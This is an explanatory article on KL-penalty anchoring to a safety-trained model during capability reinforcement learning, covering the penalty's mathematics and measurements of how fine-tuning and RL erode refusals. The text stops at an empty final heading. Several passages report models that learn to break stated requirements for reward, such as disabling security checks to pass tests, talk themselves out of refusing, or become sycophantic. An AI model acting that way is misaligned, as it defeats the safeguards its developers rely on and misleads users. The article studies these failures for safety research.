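# KL anchoring to a safety-trained model during capability reinforcement learning

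## What is KL anchoring to a safety-trained model?

KL anchoring is a way of keeping a language model close to an earlier version of itself during further training. Developers keep a frozen copy of the earlier version, estimate how far the model in training has moved from it, and subtract a penalty for that distance from the reward. They measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which quantifies how much one probability distribution differs from another. Researchers first used the penalty to keep generated text readable and to stop models from exploiting faults in the reward. Anchoring to a safety-trained model is a newer use, in which the frozen copy already refuses harmful requests and answers honestly. Developers hope the penalty will preserve that behaviour while the model learns mathematics, programming or tool use.

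### The stages of training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, which gives it most of its knowledge. A pretrained model only continues text, so it has no consistent way of answering questions or refusing requests. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches it one by training it to reproduce example responses to prompts. Preference training then uses pairs of responses, one better than the other, to shift the model towards the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to predict human judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. The last stage is capability reinforcement learning (capability RL), which rewards success at tasks such as mathematics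 or code and gives no reward for safe behaviour.

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data for every stage of its Olmo models, which shows where safety training occurs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists about 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, about 90,000 (4%) of them from safety datasets. The DPO stage has 200,000 prompts, about 12,000 of them on safety. The reinforcement learning stage has roughly 105,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, with no safety category.

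Other developers order the stages differently. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, developers often skip preference training when training models for reasoning or agent work. The eight-stage recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) puts RLHF last, after six stages of other reinforcement learning. A developer who leaves part of the safety training until the end has no fully safety-trained model to anchor to during capability training.

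Refusal training changes the probabilities of a model's responses, making the model very likely to decline a request for help with a crime. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) measured this change in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, using SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with another language model as judge. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time as a pretrained model, 8.9% after SFT in its reasoning version and 3.0% after SFT in its chat version. SFT changes much more than refusal, so the safety examples may not account for the whole drop.

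Honesty training also changes the odds, making accurate statements and admissions of ignorance more likely. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) is an early example that applied preference training directly to factual accuracy. But general preference training can reduce honesty by making a model worse at disagreeing with users, even when safety training has made it good at refusing. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (going along with the user) more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed elevated through the reinforcement learning that followed.

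### Policy, reference and divergence

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the language model in training is the policy, written π: for any prompt it defines a probability distribution over possible responses. The reference, π_ref, is the frozen model from which developers measure the policy's distance. The KL divergence between them, for a prompt x, is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × ln[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ],

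where the sum runs over all responses y. In words: take the responses the policy gives, and average the logarithm of how much more probable each one is under the policy than under the reference. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose the prompt is a harmful request and only two responses exist, refusing and complying. The reference refuses with probability 0.99 and complies with probability 0.01. After some training the policy refuses with probability 0.90 and complies with probability 0.10. Then

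KL = 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) ≈ −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

The first term is slightly negative because refusals have become less likely, and the second outweighs it because compliance has become ten times more likely. The divergence would be zero if the policy had not changed, and ln(1/0.01), or about 4.6 nats, if it complied every time. Real responses run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the log ratio for a whole response is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens.

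### The objective

Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref).

- x is a prompt, drawn from a training set D, and y is a response that the policy generates for it.
- r(x, y) is the reward for that response, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
- E is the expectation, an average over the prompts in D and over the policy's own responses to them.
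- KL(π‖π_ref) is the divergence defined above, averaged over the same prompts.
- β is a coefficient that sets the price of divergence in units of reward. At β = 0.05, one nat costs as much as a twentieth of a correct answer. At β = 0 there is no penalty.

Developers can fix β in advance or adjust it during training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) sometimes set a target divergence and used a controller that raised β when the policy's divergence was above the target and lowered it when the divergence was below. In *Lecture 10* of his course on post-training, Lambert describes a later return to small fixed values, such as the 0.05 in the Allen Institute's training code, or to no penalty.

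The reward and the divergence are both averaged over only the training prompts in D. If D contains only mathematics problems, the penalty measures how far the policy has moved from the reference on those problems, but not on requests for malware.

### What capability RL consists of

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human judgement with an automatic check. For mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues use a program that compares the model's final answer with the known one and returns 1 or 0; for code, they run the response against test cases. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the usual reason for preferring RLVR where the tasks allow it, which is that there is no learned reward model whose noise could swamp the training signal. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the method under this name as a final training stage, although Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking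 the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, credit it to the 2025 DeepSeek-R1 paper.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common algorithm for turning such rewards into updates. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and the algorithm scores each against the group's average. If two of eight responses are correct, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct response scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The update then makes the correct responses more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, a step that Ettinger and colleagues drop because it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions. When all eight pass or all eight fail, every score is zero, so the group provides no learning signal. GRPO also clips its updates, which limits the incentive to move a token's probability far from its value under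 the policy that wrote the samples. Clipping restrains each step but doesn't bound the total change over a long run, and the run behind the largest Olmo 3.1 reasoning model took 2,300 steps. The KL penalty instead compares the policy with a fixed starting point throughout the run.

Agentic RL extends the method to tasks that take many steps, in which the model uses tools such as a search engine, a browser or a command shell. The "response" is then the full sequence of messages and tool calls, which can exceed twenty turns in current work, and the reward often depends on the outcome of the task. *What Broke & Why* describes what the model learns as judgement about when to search again, which path to follow and when to stop. The *Rufus-Air* recipe has three agentic RL stages, one each for general tool use, coding agents and search agents.

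### Which model serves as the reference

The formula works with any frozen model in the place of π_ref, and what the penalty can protect depends on the choice.

The oldest choice of anchor is a pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues penalised drift from a version of GPT-2 with no safety training. Such a model is a poor anchor for refusal, because a policy that never drifted from the pretrained Olmo 3 would give unsafe answers to 39% of SORRY-Bench. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that in RLHF the reference is more often the SFT model, and how safe that anchor is depends on the SFT data. Cho and colleagues write that in RLVR the reference is usually the model from which the run starts. Some of the runs they study start from a pretrained model and others from an instruction-trained one, so two papers that both describe their reference as the starting model can be using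 quite different anchors.

A safety-trained checkpoint is a model saved after refusal and honesty training and before capability training. Picking one takes some care because later checkpoints can be less safe. In measurements by Latif and colleagues, DPO raised the unsafe rate in both versions of Olmo 3. The finished chat model had an unsafe rate of 3.9% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 3.0% after SFT alone. On AILuminate, a second set of harmful prompts, the rates were 9.8% and 4.8%. A developer who cared only about refusal would therefore anchor to the SFT model. Sycophantic agreement also rose at the DPO stage, which favors the same checkpoint, at least for this family of models.

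The last option is a copy that developers refresh during training, so that divergence is always measured from a recent version of the policy. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measured divergence from the previous iteration's policy instead of the first one, and found that the change "effectively weakens the KL regularization". The two-outcome example shows why. Moving from 99% refusal to 90% gives a divergence of 0.144 nats. If the developers then refresh the reference, moving from 90% to 70% gives a divergence of only 0.154 nats. But the policy is now 0.78 nats from the original reference and complies with three requests in ten. Refreshing the reference therefore removes most of the safety benefit of anchoring.

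### What the penalty was for

Lambert traces KL control back to work on sequence generation in 2017, before large language models. Ziegler and colleagues applied it to models trained on human preferences. They trained a small model to continue passages from novels in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. Without the KL penalty, the model answered different passages with nearly the same string of repeated adverbs ("easily easily easily"), which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. The output was still gibberish when they added a bonus for variety.

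The following year, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) trained several policies against one reward model at different values of β and asked people to judge the summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, people liked them less while the reward model's predictions stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. This is called over-optimisation. The paper included the KL term to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and to keep outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on. The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) later gave the first reason a theoretical basis by treating the penalised objective as a form of Bayesian inference.

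In all these cases, the problem was a faulty reward, and the damage appeared on the training prompts, where the penalty also applied. The reference model only had to be fluent and sensible. A math verifier is much harder to fool than a learned reward model, so the original case for the penalty is weaker in RLVR, and many recipes now omit it.

Protecting safety differs from the KL penalty's original purpose. A reward can score correctness perfectly without measuring refusal, and the behaviour to be protected mostly appears on prompts outside the training set, such as harmful requests or questions that invite a comfortable falsehood. The reference must also be a model whose behaviour is worth copying, since the penalty can only pull the policy towards what the reference does. If the reference refuses harmful requests and tells the truth, it is still an open question whether keeping the policy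 close to it on the training prompts preserves that behaviour on other prompts.

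## How much safety does capability training erode?

Further training can weaken refusal even when it contains nothing harmful. In the best-known early demonstration, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7B-Chat, for one pass over Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 rate the responses. The share of responses with the worst possible rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, another harmless instruction set, did slightly less damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage, but extra passes over the data did not always do so.

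Those runs all used SFT. In capability RL the model learns from its own responses instead of someone else's, so the damage to safety could well be different. Many reasoning models were trained with both, and they also reason at length before answering, which can itself affect refusal. A low refusal rate in a finished reasoning model could therefore come from the SFT, the RL or the reasoning.

### RLVR and SFT compared

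Cho and colleagues compared six models trained with RLVR to two trained by SFT on mathematical reasoning. All eight were built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 family. Three of the RLVR models were their own, and other groups had released the rest. Five of the RLVR models were trained on mathematics and the sixth, CodeR1, on coding.

The test had 1,418 harmful prompts in five sets. The largest, I-BeaverTails, has 1,000 prompts on a broad range of harms. The others cover hate speech (178 prompts), physical safety (100), general harmful questions (100) and polarising topics such as immigration (40). One automatic judge labelled each response harmful or not, which gives a harmfulness rate. A second judge scored each response from 0 to 4. For each prompt, the researchers subtracted the starting model's result from the trained model's. This paired difference removes the variation from some prompts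 being harder to refuse.

After RLVR, the harmfulness rate fell by 0.032 on average (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.041). After SFT, it rose by 0.2475, or about 25 more harmful responses per hundred prompts. The 0-to-4 scores moved in the same directions, falling by 0.019 after RLVR and rising by 0.828 after SFT. Cho and colleagues concluded that RLVR can improve reasoning without the usual loss of safety.

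### Results by starting model

The RLVR average is less reassuring when the six runs are viewed separately. Only three began from instruction-tuned models, which already refused most harmful requests. The other three began from pretrained or mathematics-specialised models. The table averages each model's five published rates, weighted by the number of prompts in each set.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change (points) |
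|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained) | RLVR, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, code (CodeR1) | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
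| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The six RLVR changes average about −3.3 points, which matches the published figure apart from rounding. But the entire drop comes from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to 60% of the prompts before training. The other four models all became slightly more harmful. The average change was +2.3 points for the three runs that started from instruction-tuned models, which are the relevant ones for anchoring to a safety-trained model.

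Most of these rises are too small to interpret individually. With 1,418 prompts, chance can shift the difference between two models by about 2.5 percentage points either way, if their responses vary independently. The exception is the 32-billion-parameter run, whose rate on I-BeaverTails rose from 0.099 to 0.157. That is a rise of 5.8 points, with a margin of error of about three points based on the published standard errors. On the four smaller sets, its rate rose or fell by at most 2.5 points. The two judges also disagreed about CodeR1 on I-BeaverTails, where its average harm score fell from 1.45 to 1.20 while its harmfulness rate rose very slightly.

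The last three rows give the fairest comparison between methods because every model started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. RLVR added 4 points, while the two SFT models added 15 and 34, so SFT looks much worse even after correcting for the starting model.

But the SFT models also learned far more. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, they rose from 81.6% to more than 91%, and on the harder AIME 2024 problems from 13.3% to over 50%. The RLVR model reached only 82.2% and 16.7%. The 7-billion-parameter run that started from an instruction-tuned model fell by a point on MATH500. Runs that barely changed a model's mathematical ability might be expected to leave its refusals mostly intact, so these results can't show what a longer and more productive RL run would do. The paper also describes the training data inconsistently, naming the elementary GSM8K problems in one place and the MATH training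 set in another.

Another complication is that the test prompts ended with "Let's think step by step", so every measurement includes the effect of asking the model to reason. When Cho and colleagues removed that phrase, the harm scores of their 32-billion-parameter RLVR model changed. The phrase may have a different effect on a model that has learned to write long reasoning than on one that hasn't, which could explain some of the gap between SFT and RLVR.

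It is doubtful that the KL penalty explains the small safety losses under RLVR, because its coefficient was so small. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for the 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the larger one. In the earlier two-response example, a model that switched from nearly always refusing to always complying moved 4.6 nats from its reference. At β = 0.0001, the penalty for that reversal would be 0.00046 of the reward for a correct answer, and it would apply only if the prompt were in the training set. The paper also proves bounds on safety loss under a KL penalty, but its experiments never varied β or omitted the penalty, so they don't show whether it had any effect.

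### Safety at each stage of Olmo 3

The Allen Institute releases a checkpoint of Olmo 3 after each training stage, so researchers can compare the same model before and after RL. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 436 prompts from SORRY-Bench and 1,200 from AILuminate, with one response per prompt. The table gives the share of final answers that their judge, a Claude model, labelled unsafe. Instruct is the chat version and Think is the reasoning version.

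| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Think, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.0% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 13.8% |
| DPO | 5.3% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 18.2% |
| RL | 3.9% | 7.6% | 9.8% | 15.3% |

RL did not erode refusal in the Think version, where the unsafe rate fell on both benchmarks. In the Instruct version, the rate fell on one benchmark and rose on the other, by amounts that chance could explain. The clear losses came at the DPO stage. The RL results are a useful check on those from Qwen2.5, because the RL stage had no safety category and the Think model had much more safety to lose than a pretrained model does. But Ettinger and colleagues also included instruction-following and chat prompts, which could have affected how the model handles harmful requests, so this isn't a pure test of capability RL.

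The finished Think model was less safe than the finished Instruct model, by 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench and 5.6 on AILuminate. Both gaps are larger than chance would easily produce, but Latif and colleagues warn against attributing them to reasoning, since the two versions had different training data and objectives. They also let the Think models write up to 12,000 tokens and the Instruct models only 1,024, which gave Think more room to produce something harmful.

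According to *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a comparison of how reasoning and chat models make risky choices, Olmo 3's Instruct SFT run started from the Think SFT checkpoint. The fall from 8.9% to 3.0% on SORRY-Bench therefore came from further SFT of a reasoning model. SFT on mathematical reasoning made Qwen2.5 much less safe, while this further SFT made Olmo 3 safer, so the content of the data must matter a good deal.

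The tasks used in RL matter too. The Olmo 3 release includes five RL-Zero models, which went straight from pretraining to RL. On SORRY-Bench, the model trained on instruction following gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time, compared with 20.2% for a mixture of tasks, 25.7% for code, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks. The pretrained model's rate was 39.0%, though Latif and colleagues prompted it in a different format. These models had no safety training to lose, so the results provide little evidence about erosion. But they show that unsafe rates can differ by 45 percentage points between models with the same starting point, depending on the tasks and rewards used in RL. A result for RL on mathematics therefore may not carry over to RL on other tasks.

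### The effect of thinking before answering

Users can switch thinking on or off in Qwen3, another Alibaba model family. With thinking on, the model writes out its reasoning before the final answer. Both modes use the same weights, so differences in training can't affect a comparison between them. Latif and colleagues compared the two modes at four model sizes.

| Qwen3 size (billions of parameters) | Unsafe answers, thinking off | Unsafe answers, thinking on | Paired change (points) |
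|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 |

The last column uses only prompts that received an answer in both modes, so it can differ slightly from the gap between the two rates. Thinking made every model less safe, but the increase in unsafe answers at 8 billion parameters narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0535). The increases were larger, ranging from 5.2 to 13.4 points, when the researchers counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer contained harmful help. That measure is inherently biased towards the mode without thinking, which has no reasoning to judge.

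The choice of judge affected the measured unsafe-response rate more than whether thinking was on or off. With SORRY-Bench's own judge, which measures how far a response fulfils the harmful request, the 8-billion-parameter model's rate on that benchmark's prompts was 37.1% with thinking off and 58.6% with thinking on. With a third judge, Llama Guard 2, the same model's rates on AILuminate were 3.6% and 9.1%. Thinking increased unsafe responses under all three judges, but the size of the increase varied widely.

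Switching thinking on and off in Qwen3 shows how thinking affects a model that has already been trained, so it doesn't measure how much training erodes safety. It does suggest that some of the apparent damage in reasoning models comes from thinking before they answer. A developer who compares a chat model that answers immediately with a reasoning model that thinks first will attribute the effects of both thinking and training to training.

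Unfinished responses can also distort the comparison. VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that Latif and colleagues also tested, reached a final answer on only 63.8% of AILuminate prompts. Of those answers, 18.3% were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe, which treats running out of tokens as a refusal, lowers the rate to 11.7%. VibeThinker-3B would then look safer than Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the chat model of the same size in the audit, which had an unsafe rate of 15.5%.

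Rewording a request can have an even larger effect. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fulfilled 13.1% of SORRY-Bench's original requests, as scored by the benchmark's judge, and 91.5% of the same requests rewritten in the most effective of 20 styles. A test with only plainly worded requests could miss a loss of safety that appears when requests are phrased differently.

### Where in a response refusal fails

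If thinking weakens refusal, the failure could occur while the model reads the request, while it reasons or when it begins its answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) looked for the point of failure in the internal activations of several released reasoning models. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations at one token to estimate the probability that the model will refuse. They trained it on 256 examples, made up of refusals of harmful prompts and ordinary answers from everyday chat, and it classified more than 95% of held-out examples correctly.

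Yin and colleagues then applied the probe to every token from the prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score rose during the reasoning and levelled off near the values seen in well-aligned models. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the reasoning and open the answer. They call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned reasoning models, including a Qwen3 thinking model, had little or no cliff.

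Two interventions support the idea that something specific goes wrong at that point. When Yin and colleagues cut the reasoning short to force an immediate answer, the cliff shrank and the models refused more often, which fits the Qwen3 results. They also traced the cliff to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Disabling 3% of the heads brought the rate of harmful responses below 10%. Two of the affected models, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, had given harmful responses to about 32% of direct harmful requests. The researchers caution that disabling heads may also damage unrelated abilities.

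The probe may partly detect harmful topics, because its examples of refusals all came from harmful prompts and its examples of ordinary answers all came from harmless ones. A high score in the middle of the reasoning would then show only that the model's activations still reflect the danger of the request, not that the model is on course to refuse. In either case, the information needed for a refusal is present until very late, and the model fails to act on it.

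*Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found a failure that occurs earlier, in the written reasoning itself. After training on harmless reasoning tasks, models became more compliant and could justify not refusing by reasoning that a request was less harmful than it looked. In the refusal cliff, the probe score stays high until the reasoning ends. The two failures could occur in different models, or on different requests to the same model.

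The cliff can't be a general consequence of RL, because Yin and colleagues found little sign of it in some models trained with RLVR. The distilled models that do have it learned to reason through SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, the same kind of training that did the most damage to Qwen2.5. But the study compared finished models with different histories instead of following one model through training, so it can show where in a response the failure occurs but not which stage of training caused it.

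### How large the loss is likely to be

RLVR lowers safety scores only slightly in text-only models that start with refusal training, by zero to about four points on these tests. SFT on reasoning examples lowered Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's scores by 15 to 34 points. An average over several tests can understate the loss on one of them, and the same model lost almost six points on I-BeaverTails after RLVR. The tests cover only refusal, not honesty.

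The small figure for RLVR depends on the reward having little to do with harm. Solving a mathematics problem rarely requires the model to do anything it was trained to avoid. The loss of safety can be far larger when breaking a rule helps to earn the reward. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), RL on tool tasks cut the share of restricted attempts that a model completed safely from 72.9% to 25.0%.

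For KL anchoring, the stage at which safety is lost matters as much as the amount lost, because the penalty only operates during RL. If a developer first teaches a safety-trained chat model to reason by SFT and then starts RL with the SFT model as the reference, most of the damage has already happened, and the penalty will hold the policy close to a model that has lost much of its refusal training. Using the original chat model as the reference would avoid this, but the penalty would then also pull the policy away from the reasoning that SFT taught.

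A small loss of safety also makes the KL penalty hard to evaluate. If RLVR without an anchor lowers safety by two points, an anchor can prevent at most a two-point loss, which is within the margin of error for a single pair of models on 1,418 prompts. Experiments on anchoring need either many more prompts and repeated runs, or a training task that seriously reduces safety when there is no penalty.

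## What does the mathematics of the KL penalty promise?

The best possible policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula. This policy departs from the reference only on prompts where some responses earn more reward than others. A mathematics checker gives every response to a harmful request the same reward, zero, so the best policy refuses these requests exactly as often as the reference does. Cho and colleagues use the formula to prove limits on how much RLVR can reduce safety. The algebra is correct, but the formula describes an ideal policy that real training may not come close to, and it covers only the prompts in the training set.

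### The best policy for one prompt

The objective is an average over training prompts. If developers could change the policy's responses to one prompt without affecting any other, they could maximise the average by solving each prompt separately. So take a single prompt x, leave it out of the notation, and let q be any candidate distribution over responses. Its score is

J(q) = Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) ln[ q(y) / π_ref(y) ].

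Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, find the maximum with a few lines of algebra:

1. Write the reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β ln exp(r(y)/β). The two sums then combine into one: J(q) = −β Σ q(y) ln[ q(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ].
2. The values in the inner denominator don't generally add up to 1. Dividing them by their total, Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), turns them into a probability distribution: π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.
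3. Put π* back into the score. Z is the same for every response, so it comes out of the sum: J(q) = β ln Z − β KL(q‖π*).
4. KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The score is therefore highest when q = π*, and no other distribution does as well.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the same formula using calculus. Setting the derivative of the score to zero, while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1, gives ln(π*/π_ref) = r/β plus a constant, which is why the reward appears in an exponential. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) traces the result to control theory work from 2005 and 2007 and describes the later literature on language models as largely a rediscovery.

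The formula is easiest to read as a statement about odds. For two responses a and b,

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) × exp[ (r(a) − r(b))/β ].

If answer a is correct and answer b is wrong, the reward difference is 1. The odds in favour of the correct answer then rise by a factor of 2.7 with β = 1, and by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, with β = 0.05. If a and b earn the same reward, their odds stay the same as in the reference.

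### Why refusals should survive

Suppose the training set contains a harmful request and every response to it earns zero reward. The optimal policy π* then gives each response the same probability as the reference does, so if the reference refuses 99% of the time, π* does too. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Both results hold for any β above zero.

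A prompt outside the training set contributes nothing to the objective, so every behaviour on it scores equally. But if each prompt had its own separately adjustable distribution, training would not change the distribution for that prompt, and a policy that started as a copy of the reference would still match the reference on it after training.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update. The reference is a prior belief about what to write, the reward is evidence, and π* is the updated belief. When every response earns the same reward, there is no evidence, so π* equals the reference. When rewards are 0 or 1 and β is close to zero, sampling from π* is approximately the same as sampling from the reference and discarding every wrong response.

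Removing the penalty altogether is different from making it tiny. At β = 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, including one that gives the same correct response every time. With a small penalty, the only optimal policy is the one that keeps the reference's proportions among the correct responses. If 95% of the reference's correct responses to a prompt are safe, then exactly 95% of the optimal policy's correct responses are safe too.

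GRPO as originally defined doesn't have quite this optimum. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, show that the formula is different because GRPO divides rewards by the group's standard deviation and estimates the penalty in its own way. For a question with two possible answers and large groups, the policy ends up giving the better-rewarded answer with probability at least 1/(1 + β²), no matter how small that answer's probability under the reference, as long as it isn't zero. At β = 0.04, the default in a widely used training library, that is at least 99.8%. The safety argument still holds, because the ratio of policy to reference probabilities again depends only on the reward. Responses with equal rewards keep their relative odds, and a constant reward leaves the policy the same as the reference.

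### Cho et al.'s theorems

In what is so far a workshop paper, Cho and colleagues apply the formula to safety by treating generation as two steps. The model first picks a token path, meaning a general pattern for the response, from a finite set, and then writes tokens that follow it. For a given prompt x, each path r has a probability of success g(r) and a probability of safety s(r).

The first assumption is that these probabilities are fixed for each path, so training can change how often the model picks a path, but not how successful or safe its responses are once it has picked one. The paper cites earlier studies in which reasoning patterns stayed consistent during training and largely determined success. A model could violate the assumption by learning to write slightly less safe responses within the same general pattern. The theory can handle this by counting each complete response as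 its own path, which makes the assumption true automatically, and the theorems still hold.

Under this assumption, the optimal policy multiplies the probability of each path by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β) and then rescales. Its average safety is therefore E[s × w]/E[w], where both averages use the reference's probabilities. Since E[s × w] equals E[s] × E[w] plus the covariance of s and w,

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w].

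Cho and colleagues state this result as an upper bound on the size of the change, but the proof in their appendix gives an equality, which also predicts the direction. Safety falls if the reference model's more successful paths tend to be its less safe ones, and rises if they tend to be its safer ones.

If success and safety are statistically independent under the reference model, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Cho and colleagues argue that well-designed verifiable rewards can make the two independent, for example by giving zero reward outside the targeted tasks. This works for a harmful request if the checker scores every response to it as zero, because a constant reward is independent of safety.

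The guarantee doesn't hold when the training task itself offers unsafe ways to succeed. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* describes how ordinary task feedback can reinforce violations of stated requirements without an attacker, even while the policy does more genuine work. In such tasks, success and safety are negatively correlated, and the optimal policy is less safe than the reference.

For prompts where independence fails, Cho and colleagues offer a worst-case bound:

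|change in safety| ≤ √χ²(π*‖π_ref).

The χ² divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions, is the average of (π*/π_ref − 1)² under the reference. The bound does not depend on which responses are safe, so it looks like a guarantee that holds however badly the reward fits the developer's intentions.

### A worked example with four outcomes

Suppose a training prompt asks for a program. A response is correct if it passes the tests, and unsafe if it does something forbidden, such as switching off a security check. The reference model's responses fall into four groups.

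| Response | Reference | Optimal policy as β approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and correct | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Safe and wrong | 0.7 | 0 |
| Unsafe and correct | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Unsafe and wrong | 0.1 | 0 |

The reference model is correct 20% of the time and safe 80% of the time. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy drops the wrong answers and keeps the safe and unsafe correct answers in their original one-to-one proportion. Its success rate rises to 100%, and its safety rate falls from 80% to 50%.

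The KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = ln 5, or about 1.61 nats. The χ² divergence is the sum of each new probability squared and divided by the old one, minus 1, which gives 0.25/0.1 + 0.25/0.1 − 1 = 4, so √χ² = 2. The worst-case bound therefore limits the change in safety to at most 2, which rules out nothing because safety is a probability and can't change by more than 1.

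A larger β slows the loss but also gives up success.

| β | Correct | Safe | KL divergence (nats) | √χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.5% | 72.3% | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 64.9% | 63.2% | 0.47 | 1.12 |
| 0.25 | 93.2% | 52.6% | 1.27 | 1.83 |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 50.0% | 1.61 | 2.00 |

In this example, the bound becomes vacuous once β falls below about 0.56. Developers use far smaller coefficients, so the limiting case is the relevant one in practice.

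For rewards of 0 or 1, the covariance result simplifies, and the change in safety is the gain in success rate multiplied by the difference in safety between the reference's correct and wrong responses. Here, half of the correct responses are safe, compared with 87.5% of the wrong ones. The success rate rises by 0.8, so safety changes by 0.8 × (0.5 − 0.875) = −0.3. Developers could estimate these numbers before training by sampling responses from the reference and labelling them for correctness and safety. If the correct responses are noticeably less safe, they should expect a loss of safety on those prompts, and a small KL penalty won't prevent it.

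### When the worst-case bound is empty

If each response is either correct or wrong and β is small, the bound is also vacuous for every prompt that the reference gets wrong more than half the time. Let p be the probability that the reference is correct. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy keeps only the correct responses, and √χ² approaches √((1 − p)/p), which is greater than 1 whenever p is below one half.

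The bound is informative only when the reference model succeeds more than half the time, and it tightens slowly as the success rate rises. It is 0.5 at a success rate of 80% and 0.33 at 90%. Guaranteeing that safety changes by no more than five percentage points requires a success rate of about 99.75%. Developers have little reason to train on prompts that the model already solves that reliably, and GRPO gets almost no training signal from them.

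A tighter proof would not help much. Cho and colleagues replace the square of the safety score with its largest possible value, 1, which loosens the bound. Using the score's variance instead reduces the bound in the four-outcome example from 2 to 0.8. The reference is safe 80% of the time, so the bound would still allow safety to fall to zero.

The deeper problem is that divergence doesn't depend on which responses are safe. If the reference still has a success rate of 20% and a safety rate of 80%, but all of its correct responses are unsafe, safety falls from 80% to zero. If all of its correct responses are safe, safety rises to 100%. In both cases, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is 1.61 nats and its χ² divergence is 4, as in the original example. Any guarantee based only on the divergence therefore has to allow for all three outcomes, including the complete loss of safety.

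### What the result requires

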